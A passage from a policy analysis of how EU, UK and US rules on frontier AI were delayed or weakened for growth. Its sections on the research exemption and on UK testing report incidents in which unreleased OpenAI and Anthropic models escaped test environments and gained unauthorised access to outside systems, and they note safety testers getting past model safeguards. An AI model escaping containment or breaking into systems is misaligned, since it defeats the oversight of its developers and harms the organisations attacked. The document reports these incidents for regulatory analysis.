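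In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled it out the next day. Draghi called for a pause of the high-risk rules in September, and in November the Commission proposed one. The companies got 12 to 16 months of the 24 they had asked for. Industry pressure may have changed the Commission's mind, or the Commission may have hoped the standards would arrive by August and given up when they did not.

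The softer literacy duty and the move of machinery out of the Act are better evidence that growth policy weakened safety provisions or moved them elsewhere. Neither provision depended on an unfinished standard, and in the preamble the European Union justified both changes by citing compliance burdens, overlapping rules and innovation.

The evidence for American pressure is weaker. Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI rules in Paris in February 2025, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, had said in June that parts of the Act might have to wait if the standards were not ready. That was before Trump's threat but after Vance's speech, so the dates do not rule out American influence. The content of the Omnibus counts against American pressure as a main cause. American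 developers objected most to the rules for general-purpose models, which kept their start date, whereas the change for machinery mainly suits European manufacturers. The EU-US trade deal had a clearer effect on the growth programme, since it led the Commission to sign letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm on chips for the gigafactories.

A change of government explains little of the delay, because Ursula von der Leyen was Commission president when the Commission proposed both the Act and the delay. Parliament, however, moved to the right in the 2024 election. Before the election, it passed the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Afterwards, it passed the Omnibus by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

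Standards and authorities were not ready, which probably made some delay likely whoever was in charge, at least for biometric systems and regulated products. Growth policy better explains why the delay covered every high-risk duty and why legislators loosened other rules in the same law.

### Too heavy, or too little protection

Some critics think the Omnibus did too little. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Raposo is right that the core duties survived almost intact. If those duties were badly designed, postponing them does not fix them, and companies will face the same problem in December 2027.

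In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler procedures but warned that postponement could weaken protection while AI was changing fast. They also opposed the Commission's plans for registration and literacy, and Parliament and the Council moved partway towards their position on both points. Campaign groups were still pressing EU leaders in November to back full enforcement of the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

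Parliament says the Omnibus supports companies while keeping the Act's main provisions, which is a fair description of the text. But the provisions that would have helped someone turned down for a job by a biased system in early 2027 will not yet be in force, and they may never apply to the employer's software if it keeps its exemption.

### The withdrawn liability directive

That person would also find it hard to win compensation. The AI Act gives people no right to damages, and the Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. Anyone suing over harm from an AI system normally has to show that the provider or user was at fault and that this caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence lies inside someone else's software. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in certain cases,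 presume that the fault caused the system's harmful output unless the defendant showed otherwise.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and withdrew it in October. That reason is credible because member states had shown little enthusiasm for the proposal since 2022. Growth policy probably also contributed. Virkkunen said in February that the Commission was cutting back technology rules to make Europe more competitive, though she denied that it was giving in to American pressure. The announcement also came on the day von der Leyen launched a €200 billion AI investment initiative in Paris.

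A revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and makes it easier to prove a defect. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost job or a refused loan, which are typical harms from the uses in Annex III. Anti-discrimination law helps some victims, because once they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. People whom a system rejected by mistake, for reasons unrelated to sex, race or another protected trait, generally have to rely on national fault law.

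The delay widens this gap. The Act's documentation and logging duties would have produced much of the evidence that courts could have demanded under the withdrawn directive. Until December 2027, someone suing over hiring software cannot count on those records existing, and even after that, software that keeps its exemption may not have them.

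## European Union: general-purpose models and the exemption for research

The Omnibus did not postpone the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the Commission gained the power to enforce them on schedule on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and attacked another company's systems. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. The Commission now has to decide whether the Act applies to a model that its developer has not released.

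### A late addition to the bill

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI by use, and a model that can mark exams, write advertisements and answer legal questions has no single use. National governments added a provision on general-purpose AI to their version of the bill in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and voted for duties on the developers of all "foundation models", including a duty to identify and reduce foreseeable risks.

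In November 2023, near the end of the talks, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties and proposed codes of conduct instead. They worried about young European companies such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The Parliament refused to give up the duties. Under the compromise of December 2023, every developer has light duties, but only developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks. Concern for growth therefore narrowed this safety provision before it became law, much as legislators had weakened greening before farmers received the first payment.

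### Duties, code and fines

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Under Article 53, the provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

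The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft and tampering. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

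Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other providers must show it in another way. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign any of it. Signatories to that chapter must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and must send the AI Office a report on each model that poses a systemic risk. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

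Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for high-risk systems.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that refuses. This contradicts Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, who told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. His point that a restriction may achieve little if the model stays available on the internet is more convincing.

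### Why this layer held

Readiness explains much of the difference between these rules and the postponed ones. The code was also late, but the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May and three weeks before the duties began. The AI Office organised the drafting and did not have to wait for private standards bodies. If the code had failed, Article 56 would have let the Commission write common rules instead. The duties also did not depend on 27 member states naming their authorities, because the AI Office enforces them alone.

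Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's comments at the time fit this explanation. In September 2025 she opposed delaying the Act but stressed that standards must be ready and national authorities in place (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). The general-purpose rules depended on neither. They had also been in force for three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so a delay would have suspended duties that companies had already started to meet. The Act had always given those companies a first year without fines, which made a further delay less urgent for them.

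European growth policy also had less to gain from delaying the general-purpose rules. The high-risk rules affect banks, employers and manufacturers across Europe, whereas the heavier general-purpose duties bind a small number of developers, most of them American or Chinese. This explanation is inferred from who would benefit, and the French developer Mistral, which must comply, had joined the call for a pause. American pressure did not stop the general-purpose rules from starting on time, but it could still influence penalties. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

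Enforcement also depends on staff. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 people, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Growth policy hasn't cut these resources, but they are small for the task. By late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

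### What the research exemption excludes

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research in two ways. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, such as a model built only to simulate how a fruit fly walks. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any model, including a commercial one, before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

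A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of business, with or without payment. Ordinary laboratory testing, such as checking on an isolated network whether a new model can break into computers, does not count because the developer has not supplied the model to anyone.

Use inside the company is harder to classify. Recital 97, part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the law, exempts a company's own models from the duties if their use is purely internal, is not essential for providing a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains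 that the Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, but that the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Pistillo (2025) argues for a wider reading in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. Companies usually build a model into a system with tools and permissions, such as a coding assistant that can edit files. Under recital 97, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, which under Article 3(11) includes service "for own use in the Union". On this reading, if a Californian developer gave its staff in Dublin an unreleased coding assistant, the duties would apply to the underlying model. The duties probably would not apply if only staff in California used the assistant and nothing it produced reached the EU.

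The scope of the exemption depends largely on what counts as scientific research, which the Act does not define. Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, under which scientific research means work in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while improving a production process counts as product development. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research, but using a model to make the next commercial model cheaper to train would not. Pistillo concedes that the analogy has limits, because some pure science, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, is done on an enormous scale, and general findings often end up in products.

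The timing exemption is also limited, because once a provider has released a model with systemic risk, the provider's duties cover the model's whole life, including development before the release. Signatories to the Code of Practice have promised to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. A model may therefore escape supervision until its release, but its provider may then have to answer for the earlier period.

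### The agents that left their test environments

In the OpenAI case, unreleased models escaped a contained test environment without human direction and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the Anthropic case, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. MLex reported a further incident in early September, in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website.

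*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent the two companies formal questions after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape. On 9 October the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, had held a special meeting on loss of control of AI models.

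On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

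Lawyers disagree about whether an agent's escape from a test could count as putting it into service. Scannell says that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that nobody who wrote it imagined agents escaping from a test. In this view, an escape cannot count as putting an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official accepts that the AI Office will not police testing itself but argues that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces both statements and the Commission's comparison of the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

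The comparison makes sense as policy but fits the Act's wording poorly. The legal test is whether the provider supplied the model, and a provider does not supply a model that escapes its control. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but this does not help the Commission, because an accident is not such testing. Article 3(57) defines it as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data and check that it complies.

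The Commission has a better argument if OpenAI or Anthropic had already used the models to develop commercial products with a link to the EU, because the duties may then have applied before the escape. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model "might constitute" placing it on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Stanciuc also cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would be strongest for any model the companies later released in Europe.

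Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent loose in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to clarify its interpretation and says legislators would have to update the Act if the exemption proved that broad. He thinks case-by-case assessment does not give companies enough legal certainty.

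If Scannell is right, no duty in the AI Act covers the risk that powerful agents will cause harm outside the laboratory while they are being tested. General law fills part of this gap. A hacked company can sue, and EU countries punish hacking, but hacking offences require intent, which is hard to establish when no person ordered the attack.

Growth policy is one cause of the gap, because legislators exempted research partly to support innovation and avoid undermining research, as they wrote in recital 25. The form of the law is another, because EU product rules normally start when a product reaches the market, regardless of growth policy. Drift also contributed. In 2024, legislators noted in recital 110 that models might one day copy themselves or train other models, but an agent that could escape a test and break into a company was not yet a practical problem. They completed the Omnibus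 in the month of OpenAI's disclosure and left both research exemptions unchanged.

### A fixed threshold and cheaper capability

The threshold of 10^25 operations can drift in much the same way as a minimum wage. Developers keep finding better training methods, so a given level of ability takes less and less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, the 30 months from June 2024 to December 2026 would contain 3.75 halvings. A model as able as one that needed 10^25 operations in June 2024 would now need

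10^25 ÷ 2^3.75 ≈ 7.4 × 10^23

operations, about a thirteenth as many. It would still count as a general-purpose model, but its provider would have no automatic duty to assess its risks or report incidents.

Whether this weakens the rule depends on its purpose. The Act defines the capabilities of concern by comparison with the most advanced models, which have used ever more computing. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, compared with perhaps two when negotiators chose the figure. If the aim is to supervise the leading developers, the threshold still catches them, along with some older models that are no longer remarkable. But if the aim is to supervise any model that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, the rule becomes less effective each year, because a model remains just as dangerous after a better one appears. The estimate is also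 an average over past models with a wide margin of error, so it is better evidence of the direction of the drift than of its size.

Under recital 111, the total computing used to train a model includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, which closes some obvious loopholes. It excludes the computing a model uses to answer, though many recent models do much better on hard problems when they can work on them for longer. Two models with the same training total can therefore have quite different capabilities.

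Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can do this without a new law, although the Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months. It can also designate individual models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, based on factors such as test results and the number of business users. But the threshold does not adjust automatically, so officials must decide to act each time. Lowering it would extend the heavier duties to smaller developers, including European ones that the growth programme is meant to help.

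## United Kingdom: a testing institute without a frontier AI law

The EU gave its AI Office legal powers over the developers of the most capable models. British governments instead set up an institute to test such models and relied on developers to hand them over voluntarily. Labour promised binding rules in 2024, but in December 2026 a Labour business secretary argued against them.

### The white paper of 2023

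In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its policy in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It listed five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. The government planned for existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields, with no new regulator or statute. For example, the medicines regulator would look at diagnostic software, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, would look at systems that use personal data.

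Ministers argued that rigid rules could hold back innovation and would be hard to update as the technology changed. They expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the five principles after a trial period, but no government has done so.

Like the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, this approach suits software with one purpose better than a general-purpose model. Several regulators may have a role if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but none is responsible for checking before release whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. Ministers have kept this approach for most AI. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in April, in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, that the "vast majority" of systems should be regulated at the point of use. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026),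 called the resulting legal landscape "patchy and confused". It found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but nobody coordinates their work, and that developers can pass liability on to the often weaker organisations that use their systems.

### Testing by consent

A month after the white paper, the government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the models behind tools such as ChatGPT. In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The government promised to keep the institute's budget at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it needed the money. Ministers added the institute on top of the white paper's system.

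The institute tests a model by setting it tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network or planning a laboratory procedure that could help make a pathogen. Its staff also try to get past the model's safeguards. They report their findings to the developer, which decides what to change and whether to release the model. The institute cannot require a developer to hand over a model, fix a problem or delay a release.

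At Bletchley, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, but faced no penalty for breaking the promise. Within months, Politico reported that the institute had been unable to test some models early, and Computer Weekly reported that this worried the Commons science committee. In May 2024 the committee asked the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models, according to its announcement on Wired-Gov.

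A public list of tested and untested models would also have helped measure how well the arrangement works. By Narayan's count, the institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026. Outsiders don't know how many models developers did not submit, so they cannot tell whether the share being tested is rising or falling.

### The promised bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In that July's King's Speech, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers, but its list of bills for the session included no such bill.

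Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that a bill would come within a year. It would make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into an independent public body. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. By June they were planning a broader bill, also covering copyright, that would have to wait for the next parliamentary session. That session opened in 2026, again without a frontier AI bill.

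Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at cabinet meetings. But in October the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). That month Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary", but added that the government would not rely on law alone (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

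In a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law, saying that with one Britain could lose access to the most advanced models, and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. He also said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that the interview came days after the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, called for testing before release to become the norm.

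### Growth zones, a sandbox and a duty to consider growth

In January 2025, while it still officially planned to introduce the bill, the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The investor Matt Clifford had written it at ministers' request, and they agreed to carry out all 50 recommendations. Most concern computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Clifford thought the light approach to regulation was a strength worth preserving, but he also recommended that ministers keep supporting the institute and pay for regulators to learn more about AI.

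One recommendation led to the AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps data centres get planning permission and a grid connection. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, and others followed in north-east England, Wales and Scotland. The 2025 application criteria covered power, land, planning and local benefits, but not the safety of the models trained or run there. A safety condition would have been awkward to apply because data centre operators often rent their computers to other companies, but ministers could have limited it to developers that build or lease a whole site.

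In October 2025 the government proposed the AI Growth Lab, a sandbox in which companies could test products under close supervision while some rules were temporarily relaxed. Ministers suggested starting with areas such as health care, transport and professional services, and said they would not relax consumer protection, safety rules, fundamental rights or workers' rights. The lab would have little direct effect on frontier models, because the sector rules it would relax hardly apply to them. But it would need new legal powers, so ministers were considering legislation to loosen AI rules after postponing legislation to add rules for the most powerful AI developers.

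The regulators' growth duty comes from section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015, which requires the regulators it covers to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". In particular, they must consider whether an action is needed and proportionate. The duty took effect in 2017, and in 2024 ministers extended it to the energy, water and communications regulators. A regulator that has considered growth may still act against a company.

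Under its 2024 guidance on fines, the ICO takes the growth duty into account when it decides whether to fine a company for breaking data protection law. Ministers have also pressed regulators on growth without relying on the duty. In December 2024 they asked the main regulators for ideas to raise growth, and the ICO offered a scheme that would temporarily exempt companies from some data protection requirements while they tried out new uses of data. In the same reply it offered to write a statutory code on AI, which would make the rules firmer. Neither example shows that concern for growth lowered a fine or stopped an investigation of an AI company.

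The growth duty applies to the regulators on which the white paper relies, not to the institute, which is not a regulator. These regulators must by law consider economic growth, but they have no such duty to consider the five AI principles, although the white paper anticipated one.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. It would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

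Bias had been a small part of the institute's work. In early 2024, for example, it reported that a model gave teenagers different career advice depending on their parents' background. The ICO and the equality regulator can still act when a system in use discriminates, but neither routinely tests new models before release.

Growth policy and American politics may both have influenced the change. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration of the Paris summit where Vance spoke. On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with the American developer Anthropic on using its models in public services. But the narrower remit also made sense regardless of these influences, because universities can study biased career advice, whereas work on weapons and cyberattacks needs classified information that few outside government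 have.

The renaming did not bring a budget cut. The institute had about £66 million in 2025–26, and in June 2025 the Treasury allotted it £240 million for the following years. The £100 million of 2023 was a starting sum, not an annual budget, so it is not directly comparable with these figures. In October 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

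The institute's published tests also became more ambitious. In a December 2025 report on trends, it found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, although this took more than seven hours for one model, compared with about ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. Institute researchers also helped run experiments with nearly 77,000 people on how well chatbots change political opinions, so the institute did not drop all work on social effects when it was renamed. More recently, Constantin reports, two OpenAI tools broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours.

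The institute's legal position has not changed in the same way. In November 2026, three years after the summit, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still described it as dependent on voluntary cooperation. Kyle's plan to make it an independent body had lapsed with the bill. Some supporters of a frontier law would have a different body enforce it. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, published by the Tony Blair Institute, recommends making the testing institute legally independent but argues that a regulatory role would threaten its status as a trusted technical body.

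### The interruption of September 2026

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. About two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until US officials had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". The US government has its own counterpart to the British institute.

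On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government had worked with the developers and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Ministers had raised the matter at the UN General Assembly in New York and at King Charles's gathering of AI developers in Scotland. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon as under evaluation, but Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reported that the assurance also covered OpenAI and Anthropic.

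The interruption was therefore short, and no British growth measure caused it. But as a result, by late 2026 the institute needed the White House's consent as well as that of the companies, which was all it had needed in 2023.

### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Ministers have good arguments for voluntary testing. Testers can start examining a new danger within weeks, whereas a statute that prescribed particular tests in 2024 would already be out of date. Developers also use the results. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports during work on the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

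Reynolds's argument about access is harder to assess. In the same interview, Reynolds pointed out that frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Officials also fear that the institute could lose its early access to American tools if a regulator is created, Constantin reports. If so, the institute's dependence on goodwill has become a reason not to give anyone legal powers.

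The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, has tried to measure this risk. It found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites these figures as evidence that regulation already slows British access. The figures only weakly support Reynolds. Britain had no frontier law, so the 7% must have other causes, such as data protection law or commercial priorities. The extra four percentage points in the EU may reflect its competition rules for large platforms as well as the AI Act.

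The EU's experience also suggests that developers will accept some frontier rules, since most of the leading ones signed its Code of Practice. But the EU is a much bigger market, and it does not require developers to submit models for government testing before release. A British law that did so could clash with a request like the one the White House made in September, and an American developer forced to choose might well not release its model in Britain. A law limited to risk assessment and incident reporting would be less likely to put developers off, because it would add little work for companies that already do these things for the EU. Reynolds's objection is therefore much stronger against compulsory testing than against a frontier law in general.

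Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, disagrees with Reynolds and says that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee accepts that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy, but argues that it will not spread unless people trust it. The committee says recent incidents, in which agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, have damaged that trust. Its argument is stronger for hospitals and banks, which have more to lose from a failure, than for chatbots, which spread quickly without a frontier law.

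Support for mandatory rules extends beyond one committee and does not depend on fear of catastrophe. According to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a Lords committee in 2024 called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated but still wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. In September 2026 peers went further and asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026). That month the human rights committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator, and said that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth while taking important steps on national security.

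Growth policy is only part of the reason Britain has no frontier AI law. Lack of readiness explains little, because the institute had been testing models since 2023. A change of party cannot be the cause, since Labour both promised a law and set the promise aside, though under two prime ministers. American pressure fits the timing better. Reports of the delay came a month after President Trump returned to office, and the White House later showed that it could interrupt British testing. But the growth programme makes such pressure more effective, because ministers who count on American investment have more to lose by regulating the companies that provide it. In September 2025, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain alongside a technology agreement between the two governments.

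### What a developer could refuse

In December 2026, an American company about to release a model that is unusually good at hacking could refuse to show it to the institute, or show it and ignore the results. The company would not have to give the government evidence that the model was safe or have an outsider check its claims. It would have to report that an agent had escaped during testing only if the incident triggered a duty under some other law. No British minister or regulator would have a specific power to halt the release because of what the model can do. These are all among the ten gaps the business committee identified.

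The company would still have to obey general law. The ICO can demand information from it and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the company must usually report serious leaks of personal data within 72 hours. Four regulators told ministers in November that companies must meet their existing obligations before they launch personal AI agents, according to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*. These laws protect customers and their data but do little to address the risk that a model could help a criminal attack a power company.

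Byrne's committee has itself been refused information. METR, an independent evaluator, had examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had redacted parts of the report. The committee asked for the full text. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined on the grounds that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. The committee has so far only made requests, though it can formally order people in Britain to produce documents. The Commons can treat a refusal as contempt, but it has not fined anyone since 1666.

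The government may soon narrow this freedom through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is about protecting services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. On 19 October 2026 ministers tabled an amendment on AI, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats. Smith, who opposes the amendment, reads it much more broadly, arguing that the developer of a model used by an energy company or data centre could count as a critical supplier. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. Smith also objects that the government added the amendment so late that Parliament had little chance to examine it.

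This is close to conversion, because ministers are using a bill about essential services to reach AI developers. Ministers will set the detailed duties in secondary legislation after consulting industry. Even on Smith's reading, the powers would depend on who uses a model, not how dangerous it is, so a developer could go on refusing if no essential service relied on its models.

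## United States: federal growth policy against state safety laws

The United States, like Britain, has no national law on frontier models. President Joe Biden imposed some duties on their developers by executive order, and Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. State legislatures have since written most of the binding rules, and the federal government has tried to stop them.

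Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make developers tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no new reporting duty replaced the old one. Three days after the revocation, he told agencies to undo measures taken under the order that held back American dominance in AI, and asked for an action plan.

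The change of government partly explains the revocation of Biden's AI order, since Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day, in many fields. But growth was also a declared reason, as the 2024 Republican platform had singled out the AI order for hindering innovation. The practical loss was limited because the Commerce Department had never finished its proposed rule on regular reporting.

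### The safety clauses in the AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of its 90 or so recommendations concern deregulation, data centres and exports, but several are about safety.

| What the plan recommended | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test frontier models for national security risks | The Commerce Department's testing centre published tests of Chinese models from September 2025, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of new models |
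| Write guidance on how to evaluate AI | The same centre issued draft guidance on benchmark tests in early 2026 |
| Fund research on understanding and controlling AI | The administration had already asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, a partner in this work, by more than half; Congress kept most of the money |
| Prepare for AI incidents | The federal cybersecurity agency, which was to update its response plans, lost about a third of its staff in 2025 |
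| Make federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders | The White House missed its August 2025 deadline for rewriting the screening rules |

None of these clauses was binding on developers, and the plan did not fund them. Testing probably advanced furthest because it also served military security and the rivalry with China. The setbacks came mostly from outside AI policy, such as government-wide staff cuts. The plan itself narrowed one safety provision by telling the national standards institute to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

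It also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary grants, though it accepted "prudent" state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation.

### What the states require

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Eight of the state's members of Congress intervened against it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills moved from liability towards transparency partly because of that dispute.

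California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one of the state safety laws, SB 53, in September 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

According to AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The EU's AI Act covers internal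 use only in some cases.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons such as biological ones, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evade control.

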